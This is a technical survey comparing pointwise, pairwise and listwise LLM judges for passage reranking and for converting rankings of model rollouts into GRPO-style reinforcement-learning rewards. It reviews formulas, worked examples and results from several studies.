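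Pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee usable results from a weak model. OLMo 2 1B picked the best answer 1.7% of the time in pairwise comparisons and 19.3% of the time with a listwise call. Poor judgment alone would put it near 25%, so its pairwise answers must mostly have been malformed or have led to ties.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the format. With three listwise prompts, the small Llama models averaged between 18.2% and 21.9%. That 3.7-point range is larger than the 1.3-point gap between listwise and pairwise judging across all 13 small models.

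Which format did best also depended on the task. In another test, Wang and colleagues had five small judges choose the best of up to 16 answers from one model, then scored the chosen answer on the benchmark it came from. Pointwise scoring did better than pairwise and listwise ranking, which sometimes got worse as the number of answers grew. By contrast, on the four-answer test, the same judges had averaged 13.6% with pointwise scoring and 21.4% with listwise ranking.

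Ties, as well as the similarity of the 16 answers, may explain the reversal. In the four-answer test, a tie for first place scores zero. In the 16-answer test, the program still has to choose an answer, and if two good answers tie, either choice may score well. The four-answer test may therefore have made pointwise scoring look worse than it was.

### Comparing formats at equal cost

None of these tests gives all the formats the same model and the same budget.

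| Test | Same model for each format | Candidates read per query |
|---|---|---|
| *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, text-davinci-003 | Yes | Pointwise 100, listwise 180 |
| Qin and colleagues, Flan-UL2 | Yes | Pointwise 100, pairwise 19,800 for every pair |
| Abdallah and colleagues | No | Varies by method |
| Wang and colleagues, four answers | Yes | Pointwise 4, listwise 4, pairwise at least 12 |

Wang and colleagues' comparison of pointwise and listwise judging comes closest to giving both methods equal input, but their output limits differed. When the methods used the same model, pairwise comparison always had the larger budget.

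The other formats could use the extra calls too. Comparing 20 candidates pairwise in both orders takes 190,000 tokens, enough for 31 rounds of pointwise scoring or 46 shuffled listwise calls, which is more than twice the number of listwise calls that Tang and colleagues combined. A fair test would compare pairwise ranking with a combined listwise ranking that uses the same number of tokens. Until someone runs that test, the case for pairwise comparison is strongest for models that can't write a reliable ordering.

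### Reasoning before ranking

A model can also use extra computation for reasoning. In *REARANK*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reason about the passages before ranking them. They started from 179 queries with human relevance grades and repeatedly drew 20 passages for each query to make about 12,000 lists. The model wrote several answers for each list, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

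Most of the score came from how far the model improved the list:

(new nDCG@10 − initial nDCG@10) / (best possible nDCG@10 − initial nDCG@10).

If the initial order scores 0.40, the new one 0.70 and the best possible one 0.90, the new order gains 0.30 out of a possible 0.50, which gives a ratio of 0.6. This ratio makes up 80% of the reward, and the other 20% is for using the right format. Dividing by the possible improvement puts easy and hard lists on the same scale. This worked slightly better than rewarding the new nDCG@10 directly, with a TREC average of 72.0 against 70.9.

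Zhang and colleagues then tested the models with and without reasoning, using sliding windows over 100 passages.

| Model | TREC | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary prompt | 65.5 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt asking for reasoning | 65.9 | 51.4 | 15.4 |
| REARANK, reasoning off | 68.2 | 52.9 | 16.4 |
| REARANK, reasoning on | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 70.9 | 54.3 | 17.8 |
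| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 71.6 | 54.1 | 18.2 |

Reasoning made little difference to the two general-purpose models, even on BRIGHT, whose queries are meant to require it. REARANK gained more from reasoning, but the comparison favours reasoning because Zhang and colleagues switched it off with a prompt that REARANK had never seen in training. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar prompt. Even without reasoning, the model kept 2.7 of the 6.5 points it had gained on TREC. A fairer test would train a second model by reinforcement learning to give only the ordering.

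*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) compares pointwise rankers trained on the same examples with and without reasoning. Each of the about 386,000 examples had a query, a passage and a relevance label, and one set of rankers also trained on a chain of reasoning written for each example by the model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning helped at some model sizes and in some subjects but gave no general advantage.

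More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. When Zhang and colleagues had REARANK rank the same biology passages 50 times per query, they found no clear link between reasoning length and ranking quality. These results all come from models available in 2025, and stronger models may make better use of reasoning.

The time and tokens that reasoning takes are easier to establish. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 took 90 to 120 seconds to rank 20 passages with reasoning. At that speed, ten windows in sequence would take 15 to 20 minutes per query. REARANK is much smaller, but late in training it wrote about 850 tokens per answer, roughly as many as ten plain orderings of 20 passages. A developer could instead use those output tokens for ten calls without reasoning, each with the passages shuffled. This would also reduce order sensitivity, but the model would have to read the passages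 ten times.

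## Turning a ranking of rollouts into a training reward

Developers can also use a ranking to train the model that wrote the candidates. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to one prompt, and a judge ranks them. The training program converts each rank into a numerical reward, which reinforcement learning uses to make high-ranked answers more likely and low-ranked ones less likely.

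### Rollout groups and advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, is a common method for this kind of training. It has worked especially well on maths problems, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. Each training step has four parts.

1. The model writes a group of G rollouts for each prompt, often eight.
2. A judge or a program gives each rollout a reward.
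3. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that rollout more or less likely.
4. The program adjusts the model, applying a rollout's advantage to every token in it.

GRPO has two limits that keep the model from changing too fast. It stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved a set percentage, such as 20%, from its old value, and it adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version.

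The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

An advantage shows how a rollout's reward compares with those of the others for the same prompt, but doesn't show how good the whole group is. Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 give the same advantages as 102, 104 and 106, because the mean rises by 100 too. They also give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences.

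If a pointwise judge gives all five rollouts in a group a 7, each score equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. Programs usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, such as 0.0001 in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). All five advantages are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group, although the developer has paid to generate and judge it.

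This waste can be large. When *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., 2026) trained models with right-or-wrong rewards, fewer than 40% of prompts late in training produced a mix of right and wrong answers. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2026) found a similar problem in translation, where pointwise judges often gave the top score to several translations of different quality. A ranking without ties always separates the rollouts, including those that would otherwise get the same score.

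### From rank to reward

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, describe a simple linear rule for converting a listwise ranking:

r = 1 − 2 × position/(G − 1),

with positions counted from 0. For five rollouts, the rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.707, which gives these advantages:

| Place | Position | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
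| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 3 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| Fifth | 4 | −1 | −1.41 |

Niu and colleagues use evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0 for tasks without checkable answers. Any evenly spaced rewards give the same advantages.

An uneven rule does change the advantages. If the reward is 1 divided by the rank, the five advantages are 1.87, 0.15, −0.43, −0.71 and −0.88, so the top-ranked rollout gets most of the encouragement. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) compared four rules, including this one and an evenly spaced one, when training a model to reason about images. Across the four rules, the model gave a correct answer with matching reasoning on only 53.2 to 54.7% of questions, a range of 1.5 percentage points. The choice of rule may matter more in other setups, because the ranks in this study only adjusted a reward that already depended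 on correctness.

### What ranks leave out

Under the linear rule, every untied group of five gets the same five advantages. Training therefore gives the same weight to a group with one sound proof and four failures as to a group with five slightly reworded versions of the same proof. In the second group, the order mostly reflects noise or the judge's preferences. Noise slows learning but tends to cancel out over many groups. A consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, doesn't cancel out, and the model learns to satisfy it.

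The best of five bad answers gets the same advantage, 1.41, as the best of five excellent ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. It isn't always harmful, since a model can improve on a hard prompt by moving towards its least bad attempts. But if all five answers are wrong and the judge prefers the most fluent one, training makes a convincing mistake more likely. Likewise, the weakest of five correct answers gets −1.41.

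Malformed output can also distort the reward. Suppose the right ranking is C, B, A, D, E, but the judge leaves out C and writes "B > A > D > E". If the program repairs the ranking by adding C at the end, C's advantage changes from 1.41 to −1.41. The other four each move up a place, so all five advantages are wrong. If the judge tends to omit a certain kind of answer, such as very long ones, training will discourage that kind of answer regardless of quality.

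If the judge refuses to rank, the same repair leaves the rollouts in the order the program listed them, so their rewards are arbitrary. Asking the judge again or skipping the group is safer, though skipping wastes the rollouts. If only one rollout is missing from the ranking, the program can give it the average reward of the others, which makes its advantage 0.

Pointwise scoring has a similar fault. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) assigns a default score of 5 out of 10 when the program can't find a valid score in the judge's answer. If the other four rollouts have scores of 8, the one with the default score gets an advantage of −2, a stronger penalty than last place in a ranking. But the other four all get the same advantage of 0.5, so the error doesn't create false differences among them.

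### Allowing ties or asking for scores

The most direct way to handle near-identical answers is to let the judge tie them. Jia and colleagues ask the judge to sort rollouts into tiers instead of a strict order. Each rollout earns one point for every rollout in a lower tier and half a point for every other rollout in its own tier. Its score is this total divided by the number of other rollouts. If A is first, B and C tie, and D is last, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all four tie, their scores are equal, so the ranking adds no signal.

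A judge that uses ties too freely brings back the problem of the five 7s. The listwise prompt in *Voting with the Graph* tells the judge to avoid ties unless the answers are identical in quality. A partial tie can also increase the winner's advantage. If the judge slightly prefers one rollout and ties the other four, that advantage is 2, compared with 1.41 in a strict ranking.

The judge can also score each rollout in the same listwise call. Yang and colleagues' judge writes a comparison of the translations, then a ranking, then scores that must agree with the ranking. OpenPipe, which makes tools for training language models, documents a similar method called RULER. Its judge reads all the rollouts together and scores each from 0 to 1, and the program uses the scores directly as GRPO rewards.

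OpenPipe explains that only the relative rankings matter because GRPO normalises the scores. That isn't quite right, because the gaps between the scores matter as well:

| Scores from one listwise call | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.56, 0.44, 0.34, −1.99 |
| 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1.41 |

In the first group, using scores avoids the penalty that a ranking would have given the fourth rollout. In the second group, scores make no difference. The rollouts are almost equal, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes the gaps between them as large as they would be under a ranking.

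Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, as Niu and colleagues note. Without that division, the second group's advantages would range only from 0.02 to −0.02. The strength of training then depends on the size of the gaps, so the judge has to score different prompts on a similar scale, which brings back the calibration problem of pointwise scoring. Leaving out the division doesn't help with strict ranks, because every group of the same size has the same standard deviation.

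A judge that writes an analysis before scoring also takes longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is slower than a conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. They trained it on groups of two to four translations and warn that it may be less accurate on much larger groups.

### Checking correctness first

When a program can check the answers, the judge doesn't have to decide which are correct. Jia and colleagues give each correct rollout a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and ask the judge to rank only the correct ones. They subtract the average ranking score from each correct rollout's ranking score, so the ranking shifts reward between correct rollouts without changing the total.

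Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge puts them in the tiers from the earlier example, with A first, B and C tied, and D last.

| Rollout | Correctness | Ranking adjustment | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.79 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| D | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four wrong rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |

Training no longer reinforces the best of a group of wrong answers, because all their rewards are 0. But a group with no correct answer now provides no training signal, and a group with only one has nothing to rank. If all eight answers are correct and untied, the weakest still gets an advantage of −1.53. Reducing the ranking's weight wouldn't help in that case, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

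Niu and colleagues address this with a limit on the advantages. They rank every rollout and add a small bonus to the correctness reward:

reward = correctness + τ × tanh(r_max/r − 1).

Here r is the rollout's rank, counted from 1, and r_max is the last rank. Since tanh levels off at 1 and τ is 0.1, the bonus ranges from about 0.1 for first place to 0 for last. A correct rollout therefore always has a higher reward than a wrong one.

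If all eight rollouts are correct, their rewards lie between 1 and 1.1, but dividing by the standard deviation still stretches their advantages to between −1.58 and 1.12. Niu and colleagues therefore raise any correct rollout's advantage to at least −0.001 and lower any wrong one's to at most 0.001, so the worst of eight correct answers gets almost no penalty and the best of eight wrong answers gets almost no encouragement.

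The judge has limited influence on these ranks. The program sorts the rollouts by correctness, then puts shorter correct answers first, in steps of 2,048 tokens. The judge's ranking only breaks the remaining ties. When Niu and colleagues removed correctness from the sorting, the average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 47.1 to 45.7. Removing length left it almost unchanged, at 47.2.

Both methods need answers that a program can check, so they suit maths and logic puzzles but not essays or open-ended advice. A check of the final answer can also pass a rollout whose reasoning is wrong, so Jia and colleagues added the ranking.

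### Adding a reference answer

For tasks without a checkable answer, the developer can put a fixed reference answer in the list and see which rollouts rank above it. If the reference ranks above all five rollouts, the group is probably poor, but the training program has to use that information explicitly.

If the reference ranks first in a list of six, the linear rule gives the five rollouts rewards of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1. If GRPO normalises them as usual, the advantages are again 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, so the reference has no effect. Subtracting the reference's reward of 1 instead of the group mean gives −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, −1.6 and −2, which discourages all five rollouts.

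This requires a suitable reference for every prompt and makes each listwise call longer. A reference also loses its value as the model improves, because eventually every rollout beats it. The prompt in *Voting with the Graph* can include a reference answer outside the list of answers to rank. This reference can help the judge notice errors, but because it isn't ranked, it doesn't give the training program a threshold.

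### Averaging over shuffled lists

A single ranking is a noisy measurement. Jia and colleagues had their judge rank the same rollouts four times, and the resulting rewards had an average variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13 on a scale one point wide. Averaging each rollout's reward over several shuffled lists reduces this noise and evens out position bias.

Averaging over several calls also helps show when the judge can't tell the rollouts apart. If five rollouts are identical and the judge orders them at random, their linear rewards have a standard deviation of 0.71 after one call. Averaging over ten calls reduces each rollout's typical deviation to about 0.22. Dividing by the standard deviation would scale these small differences back up to full size, so this benefit also depends on leaving out the division.

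A training run of 200 steps with 128 prompts per step needs 25,600 listwise calls, or 256,000 with ten shuffles of each group.

### GOPO

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, set the advantages directly from ranks instead of treating the loss of reward sizes as a drawback. GOPO stands for Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. The best rollout gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them:

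A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1).

For five rollouts, the advantages are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. These are the linear rule's advantages multiplied by 1.41.

Choi and colleagues' tests rank rollouts using a conventional reward model that scores each one separately, so the results are not evidence for listwise judging. Such a model usually learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Choi and colleagues argue that it should therefore be better at ordering answers than at measuring the gaps between them. With scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.10, GOPO gives the fourth rollout −1, while GRPO gives it 0.34. GOPO's value is better if the small gaps among the top four scores reflect real differences, but worse if they are noise.

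Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GOPO and with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. GPT-5 then compared answers from the two versions at the same stage of training, with each pair shown in random order. The table gives GOPO's win rates over all the stages and three sampling temperatures.

| Model and task | Average win rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 55% | 51–62% |
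| 1.7B, chat | 51% | 47–57% |
| 4B, summaries | 53% | 46–60% |
| 4B, chat | 53% | 47–60% |
| 8B, summaries | 57% | 52–61% |
| 8B, chat | 53% | 46–59% |

GOPO did better on average in all six cases, but the lead was often small. At some stages it won as few as 46% of comparisons, so Choi and colleagues' claim that it ties or wins no matter when training stops is too strong. On a separate instruction-following test, the 1.7B model trained with GOPO reached higher scores at earlier stages.

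GOPO reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half the training steps. At that point, its answers were about as good as those of the fully trained GRPO model, winning 50 to 53% of comparisons against them.

Some of this speed may come from larger advantages. With eight rollouts, GOPO's advantages are typically 31% larger than GRPO's, which gives them more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Choi and colleagues connect the faster progress to larger updates and found that GOPO moved away from the starting model more quickly. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the speed comes from using ranks.

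Niu and colleagues' writing experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of using ranks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with scores from two reward models, then again with those scores converted to ranks. The overall result on a writing benchmark rose from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. If they kept GRPO's usual division, the advantages had the same typical size in both versions, so larger updates can't explain the gains. The gains are modest, but they support Choi and colleagues' view that a reward model's ordering can be more useful than its exact scores.

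## Whether listwise judging of rollouts beats pairwise and pointwise scoring

Four studies have trained models with rewards from more than one judging format. In most of their tests, comparing rollouts in pairs or larger sets produced a better model than grading each rollout separately. It is hard to tell whether the format itself caused the improvement, because the better format usually also used more judge calls, extra information or a different reward rule.

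### The best case for each format

The case for pointwise scoring is strongest when an answer is either right or wrong. The judge can check each solution without seeing the others, and it can give them all low scores if they are all wrong. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) present RLLM, a method that uses a language model's judgments as training rewards, and they use pointwise scoring for maths. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program can't check. A judge with 32 billion parameters scored each solution without seeing a reference answer. The small model's average accuracy on five maths competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. It reached 36.1% when trained with the best of three conventional reward models instead.

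Pairwise comparison suits tasks with no single right answer, such as writing, where comparing two texts may be easier than grading one. Each rollout also appears in several comparisons, so one bad judgment has a limited effect.

Listwise judging may offer the same benefit of comparison. Yang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese restaurant notice saying that diners pay 75% of the usual price. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, graded the translations "75% off" and "25% off" separately and gave both 10 out of 10. When it graded them together, it identified the contradiction and gave "75% off" 1 and "25% off" 10. The same comparison would have been available to a pairwise judge, since there were only two candidates. Listwise judging is particularly attractive for larger groups because it still needs only one call to judge eight candidates.

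### Judge calls for a group of eight

The table counts the judge's work for one group of eight rollouts. With a pivot, the program picks one rollout at random and compares it with each of the other seven in both orders.

| Format | Judge calls | Answers read | Judgments per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| One pivot, both orders | 14 | 28 | 2 (14 for the pivot) |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 112 | 14 |
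| All triplets | 56 | 168 | 21 |
| Whole group in one call | 1 | 8 | 1 |

These differences become large over a training run. With 32 prompts per step and 1,000 steps, judging whole groups takes 32,000 calls, pointwise scoring takes 256,000, and comparing all pairs takes almost 1.8 million. Larger groups widen the gap. A group of 16 has 240 ordered pairs and 560 triplets, but a whole-group judge such as OpenPipe's RULER still needs only one call if the answers fit in the prompt.

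The last column matters as much as the number of calls. If each judgment has independent random error, averaging 14 of them reduces the typical error by a factor of 3.7. All-pairs judging could therefore beat pointwise scoring because it averages more judgments, even if comparing answers had no advantage.

### Stability, agreement and the trained model

A study can measure a judge's stability and its agreement with a trusted label, such as a human rating. It can also train a model on the judge's rewards and test that model. A judge that does well on one of these tests won't necessarily do well on another.

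Aggarwal and colleagues found that training a pointwise maths judge to score other models' solutions more accurately did not make it a better source of rewards. They trained three versions of the judge, each on solutions from a different model, and each became more accurate on new solutions from that model. When used to reward Qwen3-1.7B, the untrained judge raised that model's maths average to 41.9%. The version trained on Qwen3-1.7B's own solutions raised it to 43.4%, but the versions trained on solutions from a Llama model and from Qwen3-8B raised it to only 41.1% and 40.4%.

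Liu and colleagues found something similar with pairwise judging in *Voting with the Graph*. Their judge agreed with the label in 85.7% of comparisons with one prompt and 76.8% with another. Yet the models trained with these prompts won 50.6% and 51.6% of comparisons, respectively, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. That gap is within the variation between training runs, so the results give no evidence that the more accurate prompt was better for training.

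The four studies differ in what they compared and in whether they trained the judge for its format.

| Study | Task | Formats compared | Judge trained for its format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Open-ended requests | Pointwise, pivot, all pairs, triplets | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Open-ended requests | Pointwise, pairwise, listwise | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Translation | Pointwise, listwise | Yes |
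| Jia and colleagues | Questions about images | Pointwise, listwise | No |

### Pairs and triplets in RLLM

For open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as both the model being trained and the judge. They trained it on 1,000 real user prompts, with eight rollouts for each. In each comparison, the judge scored every rollout from 0 to 10, and they averaged each rollout's scores. They judged each pair in both orders but don't describe how they ordered the triplets.

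They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, where a stronger model compares their answers with those of a fixed opponent. The numbers below are win rates, corrected for answer length on AlpacaEval. Brackets show the published intervals, which are available only for ArenaHard.

| Judging format | Calls | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
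| Before training | None | 37.5 | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) | 6.9 (5.9–8.0) |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 (4.6–6.1) | 12.4 (10.8–13.8) |
| One pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 (5.5–7.1) | 13.9 (12.6–15.1) |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 (7.7–9.3) | 14.7 (13.3–16.5) |
| All triplets | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 (9.2–11.1) | 13.1 (11.7–14.9) |

(The published table lists 28 calls for all pairs, but the method runs each pair in both orders, which makes 56.)

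The clearest difference is on the hard prompts, where the all-pairs and triplet formats beat pointwise scoring and the pivot method by more than the intervals can explain. Triplets also scored higher than all pairs there, though their intervals just touch. On creative writing, the intervals for all four formats overlap. All pairs scored highest on AlpacaEval, 1.9 points above triplets, but without intervals it is hard to say how much that lead means. The length correction also affects the order of the formats. Without it, pointwise scoring reaches 46.2 on AlpacaEval and the pivot method 42.8.

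Aggarwal and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as a test of using more computation for judging. It is a weaker test of the formats themselves, because each rollout received one judgment in the pointwise version and 14 or 21 in the two best versions. The pivot method, whose budget is closest to that of pointwise scoring, scored higher than pointwise scoring in all three columns, but only by 0.9 to 1.5 points, and the ArenaHard intervals overlap. Most of the improvement on hard prompts came when the number of calls rose from 14 to 56. Scoring each rollout separately seven times would also have taken 56 calls, and would show how much of the improvement came from averaging.

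Some of the weakness of pointwise scoring in the table may come from using such a small model as the judge. The study also trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with two conventional 8-billion-parameter reward models, which also score each answer alone. With one, the trained model reached 43.0 on AlpacaEval, close to the best result in the table. With the other, it reached 15.8 on creative writing, higher than with any of the four formats. Neither improved the hard-prompt score, so conventional reward models are not a full substitute.

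The triplet result is also weak evidence about judging all eight rollouts in one call. A triplet judge reads only three answers at a time and judges each rollout 21 times, so its mistakes can partly cancel out. A whole-group judge works from a much longer prompt and judges each rollout only once. Aggarwal and colleagues allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens, so eight of them could fill almost 33,000. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge might well do worse with that much text than with three answers.

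### One listwise call against every pair

*Voting with the Graph* tests a listwise ranking of the whole group. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, using 1,000 user prompts. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which was given different instructions for each judging format. They repeated every training run five times, so this is the best evidence on how much the results vary.

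The pairwise reward was each rollout's win rate against the others. Liu and colleagues also tested their own method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), which removes contradictory pairwise judgments before calculating the reward. In each cell, the first number is for the 14B model and the second for the 8B model.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 / 49.2 | 7.31 / 6.58 | 7.95 / 7.65 |
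| Pointwise | 48.4 / 50.2 | 7.93 / 7.32 | 8.12 / 7.86 |
| Listwise | 49.4 / 50.8 | 7.33 / 7.38 | 8.24 / 8.11 |
| Pairwise win rate | 51.6 / 51.9 | 7.58 / 6.89 | 8.44 / 8.39 |
| Pairwise with TCR | 52.9 / 52.5 | 8.06 / 7.46 | 8.56 / 8.37 |

On Arena-Hard and WritingBench, pairwise rewards did best, followed by listwise and then pointwise. The order is clear on WritingBench, where the gaps are several times larger than the uncertainty in the averages. But on Arena-Hard, scores typically varied by about a point between runs. Listwise beat pointwise there by only 1.0 and 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. It trailed the pairwise win rate by 2.2 and 1.1 points, and these gaps are more likely to be real.

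This order doesn't hold on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations. On the first turn, pointwise rewards beat the pairwise win rate with both models. On the second turn, the listwise reward beat the pairwise win rate with the 14B model (7.44 against 7.10), while with the 8B model the two were almost level. The best format therefore depends partly on what the benchmark measures.

The compute budgets differ here too. Liu and colleagues describe one judgment per pair, so a group of eight answers takes 28 pairwise calls but only one listwise call. Counting repeats, the 28 calls include 56 answers, as many as seven listwise calls would. The study therefore shows that many pairwise judgments beat one listwise ranking on two benchmarks while using much more compute. It does not show whether they would beat an average of seven listwise rankings.

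### Contradictory pairs

Pairwise judgments can form a cycle, such as B over C, C over D and D over B. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happened with five judge models and four answers per prompt. The rate ranged from 5.0% of prompts for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They attribute such cycles mostly to random error, so the rate measures stability.

Suppose a fourth answer, A, beats B, C and D, which form the cycle above. B, C and D each have one win and two losses, so they get the same win-rate reward. TCR first orders the answers, then discards any judgment that contradicts the order. If the order is A, B, C, D, it discards D's win over B. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

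| Answer | Wins minus losses before | Wins minus losses after TCR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

In this small example, nothing shows which of the three judgments in the cycle is wrong. TCR could equally have produced the order A, C, D, B, so it replaced a reasonable tie with an arbitrary ranking. Larger groups provide more evidence. In simulations with eight to twelve answers and random errors in 10 to 30% of judgments, about 85% of the judgments that TCR discarded were wrong. But these simulations assume independent errors. If a judge consistently prefers longer answers, its judgments form no cycle, so TCR has nothing to remove.

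TCR beat the simple win rate on Arena-Hard by 1.3 points with the 14B model and by 0.6 points with the 8B model. When Liu and colleagues ran the 14B comparison again with the same judge prompt, the win-rate and TCR models each scored about a point lower, but the gap between them hardly changed. A one-point difference between separate experiments may therefore be noise.

A single listwise ranking can't contain a cycle, but it can hide the same uncertainty, because a judge that can't tell B, C and D apart in quality may still rank them in a definite order.

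### A judge trained to compare translations

A prompted judge may have had little training in ranking whole groups, which could put the listwise format at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training a listwise and a pointwise judge, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B, on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The listwise judge, GRRM, learned from groups of two to four translations, while the pointwise judge learned from separate grades. Reinforcement learning then rewarded GRRM for ordering pairs of translations correctly and the pointwise judge for grading accurately.

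Agreement is the percentage of translation pairs that the judge ranked the same way as the trusted label, including ties. The general column averages five sets of human-rated translations, with up to four candidates per source. In the challenge set, which contains slang, idioms and specialist terms, the judge had to prefer an expert's translation to a model's. Each cell gives agreement first for grading translations separately, then for judging the group together.

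| Judge | General sets | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 57.2 / 66.4 | 51.3 / 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 52.6 / 64.9 | 47.2 / 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 50.6 / 62.5 | 38.4 / 73.9 |

Judging translations together helped every model, with or without special training. The gains were largest on the challenge set, but that set has only two translations per source, so the "listwise" call is a pairwise comparison and the gains are not evidence for long lists. The general sets are more relevant, and the gains there were about 9 to 12 points.

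The scoring also counts a tie between two unequal translations as a mistake, just like a reversed order. This makes separate grading look worse than it would if the scoring counted only right and wrong orders. DeepSeek-R1 gave the top grade to between 19 and 47% of translations when judging them separately, but only 3 to 13% when judging them together. In training, however, a reversed order does more harm than a tie because it rewards the worse translation.

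A fourth judge makes the case for listwise judging less clear. Yang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on pairwise preferences taken from Gemini's labels. In use, it scores each translation alone and writes no reasoning. It averaged 62.8% on the five general sets, slightly more than GRRM, but scored only 58.8% on the challenge set, where GRRM reached 73.9%. On the general sets, then, a judge trained on comparisons didn't need to see the translations together to match GRRM.

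Yang and colleagues then used the judges to train a translation model based on Qwen2.5-7B, with four rollouts per source. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the results out of 100. BLEURT in the table is an automatic measure that compares each translation with a human one.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages | Challenge set, Chinese to English | Challenge set, English to Chinese |
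|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| Conventional reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

GRRM produced the best model in every column. Its very large lead over the pointwise judge outside English arose because the pointwise judge allowed the model to answer in English when the task called for another language. A program that checks the language of each answer might have prevented much of this. Where the target was English, GRRM led the pointwise judge by 0.8 points on ordinary text and 3.0 on the challenge set. These gaps are a more realistic estimate of what joint judging added.

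BLEURT also scores each translation alone, but it avoided the collapse and finished within two points of GRRM on the European languages. It had the advantage of a human reference for every translation, which GRRM did not need.

The result also depended on which model was being trained. When Yang and colleagues trained a version that translated without reasoning first, the conventional reward model no longer caused problems outside English. It came within 0.7 points of GRRM on four of the five scores and slightly beat it on one of those four. GRRM's only clear lead was 2.5 points on the Chinese-to-English challenge set. The pointwise judge failed with this version too.

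Yang and colleagues don't report how stable GRRM's rankings were across repeated calls or describe shuffling the translations. With four candidates, position bias may have been small, but it could have affected both the agreement scores and the rewards.

### Ranking only the correct answers

Jia and colleagues' listwise method, Groupwise Ranking Reward, ranks only the correct rollouts in each group, using at most one call per group. They compared it with a pointwise judge that graded all eight answers to each question separately, which took eight calls. Both methods used gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

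They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. "Reliable accuracy" in the table excludes correct answers that contradict the model's reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Reliable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Correctness and pointwise judge | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Correctness and listwise judge | 55.9% | 54.7% |

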